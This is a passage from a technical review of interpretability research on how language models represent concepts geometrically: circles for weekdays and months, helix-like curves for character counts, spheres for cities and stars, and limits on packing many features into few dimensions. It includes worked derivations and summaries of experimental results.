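The researchers could interpret the shapes of only a few other clusters. They do not know whether irreducible features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering method missed them. The circles are therefore good evidence that irreducible features exist, but they reveal little about how common they are.

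### Arithmetic with weekdays and months

Two tasks made it possible to check whether models use the circles. One had 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and the other had 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give. Finding a circle in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model can use it.

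For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at the weekday token to five principal components, then trained a linear probe to map these onto a circle with the seven days in order. For a prompt about Monday, they could then write in the point for Thursday and replace the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. The activation's only information about the weekday was then a position in a plane. In early layers, this pushed the model towards the answer for Thursday almost as strongly as copying in a complete activation from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than copying in the five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged.

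The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer followed the angle. They then repeated the experiment with the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which they had found without the arithmetic prompts. At layer 8, this plane changed the difference between the raw scores (logits) of the old and new answers by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained on the prompts. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still changed the difference by 2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect. The probe had apparently fitted details of layer 8 that the autoencoder had not.

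In a separate test, phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" fell on either side of Monday, toward Sunday and Tuesday respectively. Positions between the seven points are therefore meaningful too, which we would not expect if the model represented the days as unrelated labels.

A model can represent a concept on a circle without adding by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents months on a circle, but it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It adds using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suit ordinary decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. It uses the same mechanism for other cyclic concepts.

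The two results are compatible, because writing a new month onto the circle would change the answer under any procedure that starts by identifying the month in the prompt. The intervention shows that two dimensions are enough to supply the month to the rest of the network, but it can't show whether the network then computes the answer by rotation or by converting to decimal numbers.

### Counting characters in a line

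*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the most complete account of a curve and how a model uses it. Much training text, such as source code and old emails, has lines of limited width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how long the lines are and whether the next word will fit. The input does not give this information directly, because tokens are not labelled with their lengths.

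Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 average vectors. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance. The averages form a helix-like curve in the first three components, and the other three contain a further twist. The curve has one intrinsic coordinate, the character count, and lies in a subspace of about six dimensions.

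A linear probe along a single direction predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Someone who used only this probe might have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count along a line.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses the six dimensions. Removing the leading components of the count from an early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the second test, the researchers took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average vector for its true count with the average for a different count, only within the six-dimensional subspace and at three adjacent layers. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

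The model uses the curve in three steps. First, certain attention heads compare the current count with the widths of earlier lines, which the model stores on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. Each head multiplies the count and width vectors by learned matrices, takes the inner product of the results, and attends most to the token with the largest product. The matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count of 45, for example, aligns with a width slightly above 45. The head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

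Next, several heads with different offsets combine to estimate how many characters remain. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of three heads' outputs separates them. Two components explain 92 per cent of the variance for this smaller range of numbers. Finally, the model places the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Whether the word fits depends on the difference between the two numbers, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a token followed by a line break above one that wasn't 91 per cent of the time.

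Building the curve also takes several components. Each of the five important heads in the first attention layer writes along a nearly straight ray, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. Together they predict the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 when the second layer's heads are included. An analysis of any one head would find a nearly one-dimensional output and miss the curve.

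### Dates, cities and the night sky

Curves for weekdays and character counts came from close study of one concept at a time. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, offer a general way to compare possible shapes. The researcher first chooses a shape and works out the distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) that it implies between any two values of the concept. For dates on a circle, this is the straight-line distance between two points on it, so 31 December is close to 1 January. The method then finds the linear projection W that makes distances between activations match, by minimising

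Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over pairs of activations xᵢ and xⱼ. A score called stress measures the remaining mismatch on examples that played no part in the fitting.

Tiblias and colleagues tested how well seven shapes fit the representations of concepts such as dates and durations in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their prompts described three people and asked, for example, who took a bus first. Dates fitted a circle best, while durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, on which a week and a month are about as far apart as a month and a few months. The researchers warn that this result may come from their choice of durations, which were spaced logarithmically.

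The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt ended by asking which person was born in spring, the same dates formed separate clusters at the end of the prompt instead of a circle. So a concept does not necessarily have one fixed geometry in a model, and a subspace found with one kind of question may not suit another. Different shapes often scored so closely that the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to pick the best fit, and the researchers suggest that several geometries may coexist.

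They also added random noise to the first layer at the date token. Noise in as few as two of the dimensions the method found lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is evidence that the model depends on the information in the dimensions the method found. It doesn't show whether the dates lie on a circle, because noise would destroy that information either way.

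For cities, a sphere fit better than the flat and cylindrical alternatives in all three models tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better, and the next best shape scored 2.12. Two coordinates specify a point on a sphere, but the sphere itself needs three dimensions. It also cannot be split into independent parts, as a flat map can be split into latitude and longitude.

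Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for the same shape in models' representations of the night sky. They put 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 other objects into 25 prompts each, such as "on star charts X sits beside", and ran the 4,700 prompts through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They kept the top eight principal components of the final token's activation and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a unit sphere. To test the map on an object, they left that object out of the fit.

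In six of the seven models, the best layers gave R² values of about 65 to 85 per cent and median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees, so the map is clearly real, but it is coarse, since a constellation's typical radius is 10 to 15 degrees. The linear map uses eight components and is fitted to 187 other objects, so it has little room to succeed by memorising.

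Berdnikov and Liokumovich ran controls for two other maps that could resemble a sphere: a flat chart and a three-dimensional model of space. Astronomers usually record positions by right ascension and declination, the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude. On a flat chart, right ascension jumps from 360 degrees to zero at one edge. They split the distances between activations into contributions from each coordinate and found none from right ascension, which rules out a flat chart in those eight components. They also found no consistent link between a star's distance from Earth and its distance from the centre of the sphere, so the map is not a three-dimensional model of space.

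How the models use the sphere is unknown, because the study included no interventions. When asked for coordinates, models that can reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within one degree, far more precisely than the sphere allows. gpt-oss-120b did this too, even though its activations contained little trace of a sphere. The sphere may also result from the prompts, which ask for a neighbour. Two objects that are close in the sky should therefore lead to similar next-word predictions, which could by themselves bring the final activations close together. The sphere for cities came earlier and has much the same form, although Berdnikov and Liokumovich believe that theirs is the first curved, irreducible feature of more than one intrinsic dimension.

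### Inferred means and spreads

Some quantities that a model represents never appear in the prompt and must be inferred. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with a mean of 500. In both cases, the activations traced a smooth, strongly bent curve.

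Linear probes told neighbouring means apart with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less useful the further along the curve the researchers applied it. The direction that best represents "a higher mean" therefore changes along the curve.

This matters for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Moving in a straight line from the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 shifted the model's predictions, but the predictions were spread far too widely at a mean of 500. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. A similar method that followed the probes instead of the activations worked only for means between about 300 and 500.

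Mean and spread together define a surface with two intrinsic coordinates. Sarfati and colleagues found that adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread does not reproduce this surface. The dimensions needed for two concepts separately may therefore not be enough for their combinations. This evidence all comes from lists of numbers, where researchers know the right answer, and it is unclear whether a model's inferences about people or events have a comparable shape.

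### Why one number takes several dimensions

If a model stored the 150 character counts along a straight line with a gap of δ between neighbours, the two ends would be 149δ apart. Either the vectors would have to be very long, or the gaps would be so small that noise could make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish. Rescaling each vector to a standard length before the next layer leaves even less room, because a straight line then covers at most 180 degrees of angle. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep all the counts apart, but it would use 150 dimensions and place 42 no closer to 43 than to 140. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbours close and distant values well separated, without long vectors.

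A curve also permits more kinds of computation. A linear operation on a single dimension can only stretch or shift it, so the product of two stored numbers grows as either one grows. When the values lie on a curve in several dimensions, a matrix can rotate one set of values relative to another so that their inner product is largest when the two values differ by a chosen amount. The attention heads that detect the end of a line work this way. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a related reason for using more dimensions. An arc in two dimensions is enough if later layers only need to read a number z with a linear function. If they also need higher powers of z, up to zᵖ, the construction takes p + 2 dimensions.

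One can work out the best curve for the simplest case, a ring of n equally spaced values. Let value j have the angle θⱼ = 360° × j/n, and suppose that the desired similarity between two values depends only on the number of steps d between them. Call it f(d). In the n × n matrix of similarities, each row is then the row above it moved along by one place. Multiplying such a matrix by a wave that goes up and down m times around the ring gives back the same wave, multiplied by a number:

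Σⱼ f(i − j) cos(mθⱼ) = λₘ cos(mθᵢ), with λₘ = Σ_d f(d) cos(mθ_d).

The same holds for sin(mθⱼ). These waves are called Fourier modes, and they are the eigenvectors of the matrix, the patterns that it only rescales. If no λₘ is negative, the following vectors have exactly the desired similarities as their inner products:

vᵢ = √(2/n) · (√(λ₀/2), √λ₁ cos θᵢ, √λ₁ sin θᵢ, √λ₂ cos 2θᵢ, √λ₂ sin 2θᵢ, …).

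(When n is even, the last wave appears once and needs a smaller factor.) If only k dimensions are available, the closest approximation in squared error keeps the k modes with the largest λₘ. For a similarity that fades smoothly with distance, these are the slowest waves.

If each of the twelve months should have a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to the months next to it and 0 to all others, then λₘ = 1 + cos(30° × m), which gives 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0 for m from 0 to 6. The table compares these desired similarities with those of a plain circle, which uses only the first pair of waves, and of a five-dimensional version, which uses the constant and the first two pairs. Both versions use vectors of length one.

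| Months apart | Desired | Plain circle | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.87 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0.15 |

The extra dimensions separate months that are two steps apart much better than the circle does, and they stop opposite months from being negatives of each other. But they also make the similarity drop below zero and then rise again as months get further apart. Seen in three dimensions, such a curve ripples like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in Haiku. A probe for one character count responds most strongly to that count, less to its neighbours, negatively to counts further away, and then slightly positively again. In superposition terms, this is interference between values that share too few dimensions.

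A single matrix can also slide the whole Fourier curve along itself. For the months, it turns the first pair of coordinates by 30 degrees and the second by 60, which moves every month to the position of the next one. A head needs this kind of shift to compare a character count with a slightly larger width. Most other strongly bent curves cannot be shifted this way. Character counts do not form a ring, and their spacing changes along the line, so the derivation fits them only approximately. Even so, Fourier modes accounted for at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which by construction explain as much variance as that number of dimensions can.

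### Where the desired similarities come from

The derivation starts from a table of similarities and does not explain why a model would learn that table. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. They began with word-embedding models, a simpler and older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector. Such models learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries are roughly

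log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. An entry is positive if two words appear together more often than chance would predict.

In Wikipedia, the value for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The twelve months therefore produce the kind of matrix in the derivation, with Fourier modes as its eigenvectors, and the word vectors form a rippled ring. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline with distance describes the data well. If the positions run from −1 to 1 and the decline has a length scale of σ, the variance along each of the two directions for wave n is proportional to

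2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

For many points and a σ of half the cycle, this formula puts 59 per cent of the variance in the first pair of dimensions and 82 per cent in the first three pairs. Each later pair adds gradually less, so the number of dimensions needed depends on the accuracy one wants.

Historical years form a line with two ends rather than a ring, so the theory predicts an open curve whose waves do not complete a whole number of cycles. For places on a map, it predicts waves in two directions. These predictions closely matched word embeddings and also agreed well with the activations of large language models. The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a year from a rippled curve, because a sum of waves in the right proportions approximates a straight line. For a concept with one intrinsic coordinate, the squared error of this approximation falls roughly in inverse proportion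 to the number of components. The probe that accurately read character counts from Haiku is consistent with this explanation.

In an ablation, the researchers deleted every entry for a pair of months from the matrix, leaving no direct information about which months go together. The 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary still put the months (excluding May, which is also a common verb) in a circle in the right order. The missing information comes from other words: "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. With many such words, the yearly pattern becomes one of the strongest in the matrix, so deleting 144 entries barely changes it. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but words for numbers were not.

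On this account, the circle comes from predicting text, whether or not the model does arithmetic with months. That would explain why GPT-2 has circles it cannot use, and why Llama can have a circle of months but add in decimal. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but a language model also adjusts its vectors to the context. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer, and the theory does not yet explain this.

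Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the number of days between two dates. If similar values have similar vectors, and the similarity of nearby vectors depends only on the distance between their values, then distances along the curve the vectors form are proportional to distances between the values, however much the curve bends. For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, the two kinds of distance had a correlation of 0.97.

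In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order along the curve, but recent years were further apart, so the distances did not match the number of years. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and the correlation rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after the plain number of years had failed to fit, so it is best treated as a hypothesis for other models.

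Their analysis of the text-embedding model worked only after they restricted it to the first few principal components. The discarded components often had a clear structure too, so they, like Olah, do not accept that those components are mostly noise. Similarity in meaning may involve much more than a date or a hue, in which case the low-dimensional curve would be one part of a larger shape. Even the weekday circle in Mistral 7B also moves up and down along a third component, which was not visible in a two-dimensional plot.

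### What averages, templates and chance can produce

Some results are low-dimensional only because of how the experiment was designed. The number of averages limits how many dimensions they can span, just as sample size limits whole-model counts. After centring, the average activations for the seven weekdays span at most six dimensions, and those for the twelve months at most eleven. This is true of any model, even one with random weights, so we would learn nothing about a model from finding that its weekday averages span six dimensions.

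A probe has even more freedom. Unless the seven averages lie in a smaller subspace, a linear function with a constant term can map them to any seven points, including a circle with the days in alphabetical order. Engels and colleagues restricted the probe to five principal components, but this removes only a little of the freedom. A trained probe that finds a weekday circle is therefore weak evidence on its own.

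The stronger evidence comes from tests that could have failed. PCA is not given the order of the days. If seven points were arranged randomly around a centre, the chance of finding them in the right order, in either direction, would be 1 in 360. For twelve months it would be about 1 in 20 million. Searching several pairs of components makes a chance match more likely, but not by nearly enough to explain the result for the months. The intervention adds a different kind of evidence, because it reduced the weekday information at one token to two numbers and the model's answers still followed those numbers.

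The averages for 150 character counts could span up to 149 dimensions, so six is a meaningful reduction. But those six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance among averages, and averaging removes most of what distinguishes tokens with the same count, including their meaning. The six dimensions might hold only a small part of the variance in individual activations. The waves also call for some caution, because PCA can produce them from smooth data that do not oscillate.

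Repetitive prompts, which lower the dimension counts for whole models, can also push a single concept into the leading components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested this by replacing their questions about neighbours with general ones, such as questions about an object's age or the origin of its name. The sphere disappeared from the top eight components, and only a weak trace remained in the top 32. Position in the sky had been among the leading directions because the original prompts were about it. A subspace can carry a concept reliably and still account for very little of the variance in a model's representations of ordinary text.

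Other shapes are easy to find because the space has so many dimensions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of features as directions to categories such as "animal". They reported that categories form polytopes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra, and that levels of a hierarchy lie in perpendicular directions. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues got similar results from random data. Groups of unrelated words also formed simplices, the simplest polytopes, as did groups from an untrained unembedding matrix.

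Both effects follow from the model's width. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so they are nearly perpendicular. Any four points that do not share a plane form a tetrahedron, and a linear map can make that tetrahedron regular. A good fit to four equally spaced clusters, such as the seasons, therefore shows that a model separates the categories, but not that it arranges them in a special way.

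An ordered curve with many values is harder to produce by chance. Tiblias and colleagues checked this by shuffling the labels for durations and starting dates and refitting the same flat shape. The score fell from 2.17 to 0.47 in Llama 3.2 3B, and by about as much in the Qwen and Gemma models.

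## Whether many features can share a small subspace

A single feature may need only two to eight dimensions, but a model has too many features to give each its own dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. A whole family of features, such as those for all emotions or all animals, might even share a few dozen dimensions. How tightly a model can pack features depends much more on how many are active at once than on how many there are.

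### Interference between random directions

Two random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions typically have an overlap u·v of about 1/√d in size, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, the overlap is the first entry of v. The squares of v's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d.

Now suppose k features are active at strength 1, and a probe along u reads a feature that is not active. The probe returns the sum of k overlaps. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel. Their variances add to k/d, so the typical error is √(k/d).

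| Active features | 4,096 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

An active feature gives a reading of about 1, so suppose we count a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, about 3 in every million inactive features are wrongly counted as active. In 64 dimensions, the share rises to 29 per cent. Reducing the error in 64 dimensions to 0.11, its level in 4,096 dimensions, would require fewer than one feature to be active at a time.

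Choosing the directions more cleverly barely lowers the average. Consider the m × m matrix of overlaps between m directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are above zero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared overlaps, and it is smallest when d eigenvalues are equal to m/d. Leaving out the diagonal, the average squared overlap is therefore at least

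(m − d) / (d(m − 1)),

which is close to 1/d when m is much larger than d. For 1,000 features in 64 dimensions, the typical overlap can't fall below 0.121, compared with 0.125 for random directions. A model does have a choice about which pairs overlap, and an overlap between two features that are never active together does no harm.

### Representing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, Az = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe bᵢ that recovers its value to within a small error, so that |bᵢ·Az − zᵢ| < ε. They ask how many dimensions each property requires when any k or fewer of the m features can be active.

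If features can be read by any method, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. Many combinations of features could produce the same activation, but for a suitable A, the one with the smallest total strength is exactly the right one. However, finding it requires solving an optimisation problem for every activation. Attention and MLP layers start by multiplying their input by a matrix, so they can use a feature immediately only if a linear function can read it.

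Linear reading requires more dimensions than nonlinear reading. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions suffice for linear reading and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. With a million features (m) and 50 active at once (k), and ignoring constant factors, the nonlinear requirement of k log(m/k) is about 500, while k² log m is about 35,000. The constants are too uncertain to take these numbers literally, but the formulas still show how the requirements grow. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles k log(m/k) and quadruples k² log m, while squaring the total number of features only about doubles either.

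The proof that k² log m is enough uses random directions. Fill each feature's vector with entries of +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and use the same vector as its probe. The overlap between two such vectors is an average of d coin flips, and the chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs. So if

m² exp(−dμ²/2) < 1, or equivalently d > 4 ln m / μ²,

at least one choice of signs keeps every overlap below μ. With at most k features interfering, setting μ = ε/k keeps the total error below ε. The number of dimensions is then about 4k² ln m / ε².

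The lower bound uses a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ·aⱼ, the response of probe i to feature j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. Each row must have fewer than 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. Otherwise, at least k of them would have the same sign, and activating those k features together would make the probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

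A low-rank matrix can't avoid them, though. Noga Alon showed that if an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and every other entry is smaller than δ, its rank is at least about log n / (δ² log(1/δ)). Garg and colleagues apply this with δ = ε/k to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, every such group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of linked points, then gives a minimum number of interfering pairs. That minimum forces 2k of them into a single row, which is a contradiction.

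The lower bound still applies after a layer's non-linear step, because it also holds for probes that only have to detect whether a feature is on or off. If the linear readings for "on" and "off" are in the wrong order, an increasing function can't reverse them.

Both bounds apply to every combination of k features, including those whose interference all has the same sign, so they are much stricter than the √(k/d) estimate. For a million features, 4,096 dimensions and an error below 0.5, the random construction guarantees success with only four active features, whereas a typical combination of 50 causes few mistakes. A language model can tolerate occasional errors, so the typical figure is probably the better guide to what it can store. But features in real text are not independent, and if those that tend to occur together also overlap with the same sign, their errors add up instead of cancelling.

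### Packing a family into its own subspace

The same arithmetic applies to a family of features confined to a subspace, as long as the rest of the activation is perpendicular to that subspace. Here d is the dimension of the subspace, m is the number of features in the family, and k is the number active at once. A thousand animals could share 64 dimensions if few sentences mention more than two, since the typical error would be 0.18, but a thousand personality traits could not fit in the same space if dozens of them apply to the same person and each has to vary independently.

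If exactly one feature is active at a time, always at the same strength, a plane is enough in principle to represent many features. With 1,000 features evenly spaced around a circle, a threshold on the reading along each feature's direction can identify the active one. But if the active feature's reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.99998, so very slight noise would cause confusion between them.

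Some families of features need fewer dimensions than the bounds suggest because their members do not vary independently. For example, someone described as compassionate is usually also kind, so a model could store much of the information about both traits in one number.

The vectors of a family can also look more crowded than they are. Garg and colleagues give an example with features aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and probes bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*. Each feature has its own direction cᵢ, all the features share a\*, and all the probes share b\*. These directions are all nearly perpendicular to one another. If λ is 3, any two features have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and so do any two probes. Yet the interference can be small, because the probes are nearly perpendicular to a\*. A singular value decomposition of the features would put about 90 per cent of their squared length along a\*, making the family look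 almost one-dimensional, even though the other 10 per cent contains everything that distinguishes one feature from another.

This arrangement needs long vectors. If all features and probes have length about 1, each probe must point in nearly the same direction as its feature, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

### A thousand concepts in Qwen3-8B

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured a large family of this kind, using 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, or admitting an error and hiding it. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres, and matching stories on the two sides started from the same situation. The vector for a pair is the average activation on one side minus the average on the other. With these vectors, the researchers could identify examples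 of the concepts in real conversations and web pages, and adding the vectors to a model's activations changed its answers in the expected direction.

The researchers scaled the vectors from layer 25 of Qwen3-8B to length one and calculated their singular values. The participation ratio was 10.3, compared with about 830 expected for the same number of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The top four singular directions accounted for 50 per cent of the total squared length and the top six for 64 per cent, but it took 46 to reach 90 per cent.

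For unit vectors, the average squared overlap is about 1 divided by the participation ratio, so the typical overlap between two of these concepts is about 0.31, compared with 0.016 for random directions. If the probe for each concept were just the concept's own vector, ten other active concepts with random signs would produce an error about as large as the signal. Scherbakov and colleagues similarly warn that a high reading for one concept may come from a related one.

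The concepts are still distinct. The median concept has about two-thirds of its energy in the six leading modes, so two such concepts that matched exactly in those modes would have a cosine similarity of only 0.67 if the rest of their vectors were perpendicular. To test whether close neighbours were different, the researchers computed each concept's vector twice, once from each half of its stories. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the measurement error. The six modes therefore capture much of what the concepts have in common, but projecting onto them could merge concepts that are distinct in the full space.

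The leading mode has 23.8 per cent of the energy and runs from bad to good, with exploitation and sabotage near one end and collaboration and earning trust near the other. The next five concern order, authenticity, status and influence, admitting uncertainty, and tradition. All six also appear in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the concepts' positions along them correlate at 0.93 to 0.99 with their positions in Qwen.

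To check the label on the first mode, the researchers computed a sentiment direction by subtracting the average activation for one-star Amazon reviews from that for five-star ones. A random five-star review scored higher along this direction than a random one-star review 97.8 per cent of the time. In the middle layers, the direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept vectors, which nearly coincides with the first mode. This similarity is far greater than chance would produce. However, the shared component accounts for only 9 per cent of the squared length, so the first mode is related to review sentiment but is not the same direction.

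The choice of concepts partly explains the result. The researchers selected them for their relevance to AI safety, from classes such as moral principles, personality traits and honest or deceptive behaviour. Most such pairs have a good side and a bad side, which helps explain why the strongest mode separates good from bad. The list also has many near-synonyms. Twenty-nine of the concepts, including consensus, mediation and diplomacy, form a group with an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in Qwen. A list of animals, chemicals and place names could have a very different spectrum.

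Subtracting one side from the other also removes whatever the two sets of stories share, such as their subject, so the participation ratio of 10.3 does not include this shared part. Scherbakov and colleagues measured it separately and found that, in the middle layers, it was about as long as the difference between the sides and nearly perpendicular to it.

Emotion vectors have a similar spectrum. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies PCA to vectors for 171 emotions in a Gemma model. The first component runs from terrified and hysterical to cheerful and kind, and accounts for 26.7 per cent of the variance, close to the 27 per cent in the original study of another model. The next two account for 13.4 and 11.6 per cent. These three shares alone put the participation ratio below 10. But emotions, too, are concepts that people ordinarily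 sort into pleasant and unpleasant.

### Larger dictionaries and more languages

Sparse autoencoders provide a broader sample of features, because nobody chooses the features in advance. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied the dictionary directions of autoencoders with about 16,000 entries, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, the variance along the nth principal component was roughly proportional to n^(−0.47). In early and late layers, the exponent was about −0.25. Random directions would give a much flatter spectrum, so the dictionary directions vary more along some dimensions than others.

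However, the variance declines slowly. With an exponent of −0.47, the hundredth component still has 11 per cent as much variance as the first. The researchers fitted the law only to the first 100 components. If it held for all 2,304 dimensions of the model, those 100 would account for less than a fifth of the variance, and the participation ratio would be about 1,200. A general dictionary therefore seems to spread over much of the space, though selected families of features may be concentrated in a few modes.

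A family of features can also occupy far more dimensions than it needs. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) show that the number of extra dimensions a model needs to represent the same meanings in L languages grows only as log L. Their condition is that translations of a sentence must lie closer to each other than to sentences with other meanings. The k² factor does not appear here because each text is in only one language.

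Their construction joins a vector for the meaning to a short vector for the language, in separate dimensions. The language vectors must be similar enough to keep translations close together, but different enough to tell the languages apart. They show that 30 dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, again by choosing the language vectors at random. Each pair of language vectors has about a 1 in 30 million chance of being too similar or too different. There are 24.5 million pairs, so the expected number of failures is about 0.82, and since this is below 1, at least one arrangement must have no failures.

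Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer text encoders covering up to 100 languages, and these models did not match the construction. The researchers collected the differences between the vectors of sentences and their translations and calculated how many dimensions these differences occupied. The number rose with the number of languages, up to half of the model's width. The language dimensions also overlapped heavily with the dimensions for meaning, whereas the construction keeps them apart.

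The figure of one half comes from a version of the participation ratio that uses singular values instead of their squares, which gives higher results. For the earlier example spectrum, with one singular value of 30 and ninety-nine of 1, it gives 16.7 instead of 1.2. The differences between translations reflect both language and any inconsistency in how a model represents a particular sentence. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and much larger models may behave differently. But a compact arrangement can clearly exist even if training does not produce it.

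### Animals and attributes

In some families of features, overlap between directions could be part of what the model represents, rather than a source of error as it has been so far. For example, a model might have 1,000 animal features in a 50-dimensional subspace whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a combination of these attributes, with typical weights of about 1/√50, or 0.14. One part of the network reads the "elephant" direction to look up where elephants live. Another reads the "size" direction to compute whether an animal or a piece of furniture fits through a door.

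This gives 1,050 features in 50 dimensions, and a linear probe can read all of them. When the text mentions an elephant, the activation is

x = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀,

where the fᵢ are the animal directions and only the coefficient for "elephant" is large. But it is also

x = s₁g₁ + … + s₅₀g₅₀,

where the gⱼ are the attribute directions and sⱼ is how large, furry and so on an elephant is. Adding the two sums gives 2x instead of x. Halving every coefficient fixes the total, but the coefficients then no longer match the values that the network reads.

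Each of the 1,050 features is one-dimensional and linearly readable, but together they do not form a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct x from a single sum, so it can't include all of them with their true values. If it uses the animal features, the part of the network that reads size appears to depend on 1,000 separate features. If it uses the attribute features, the lookup for elephants appears to depend on 50.

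One objection is that only the attributes are real features here, and that "elephant" is a name for a common combination of them. If an elephant is only its attributes, the model can't represent a tiny elephant, or distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. To have a true concept of an elephant, the model would need a separate label that it can combine with any attributes.

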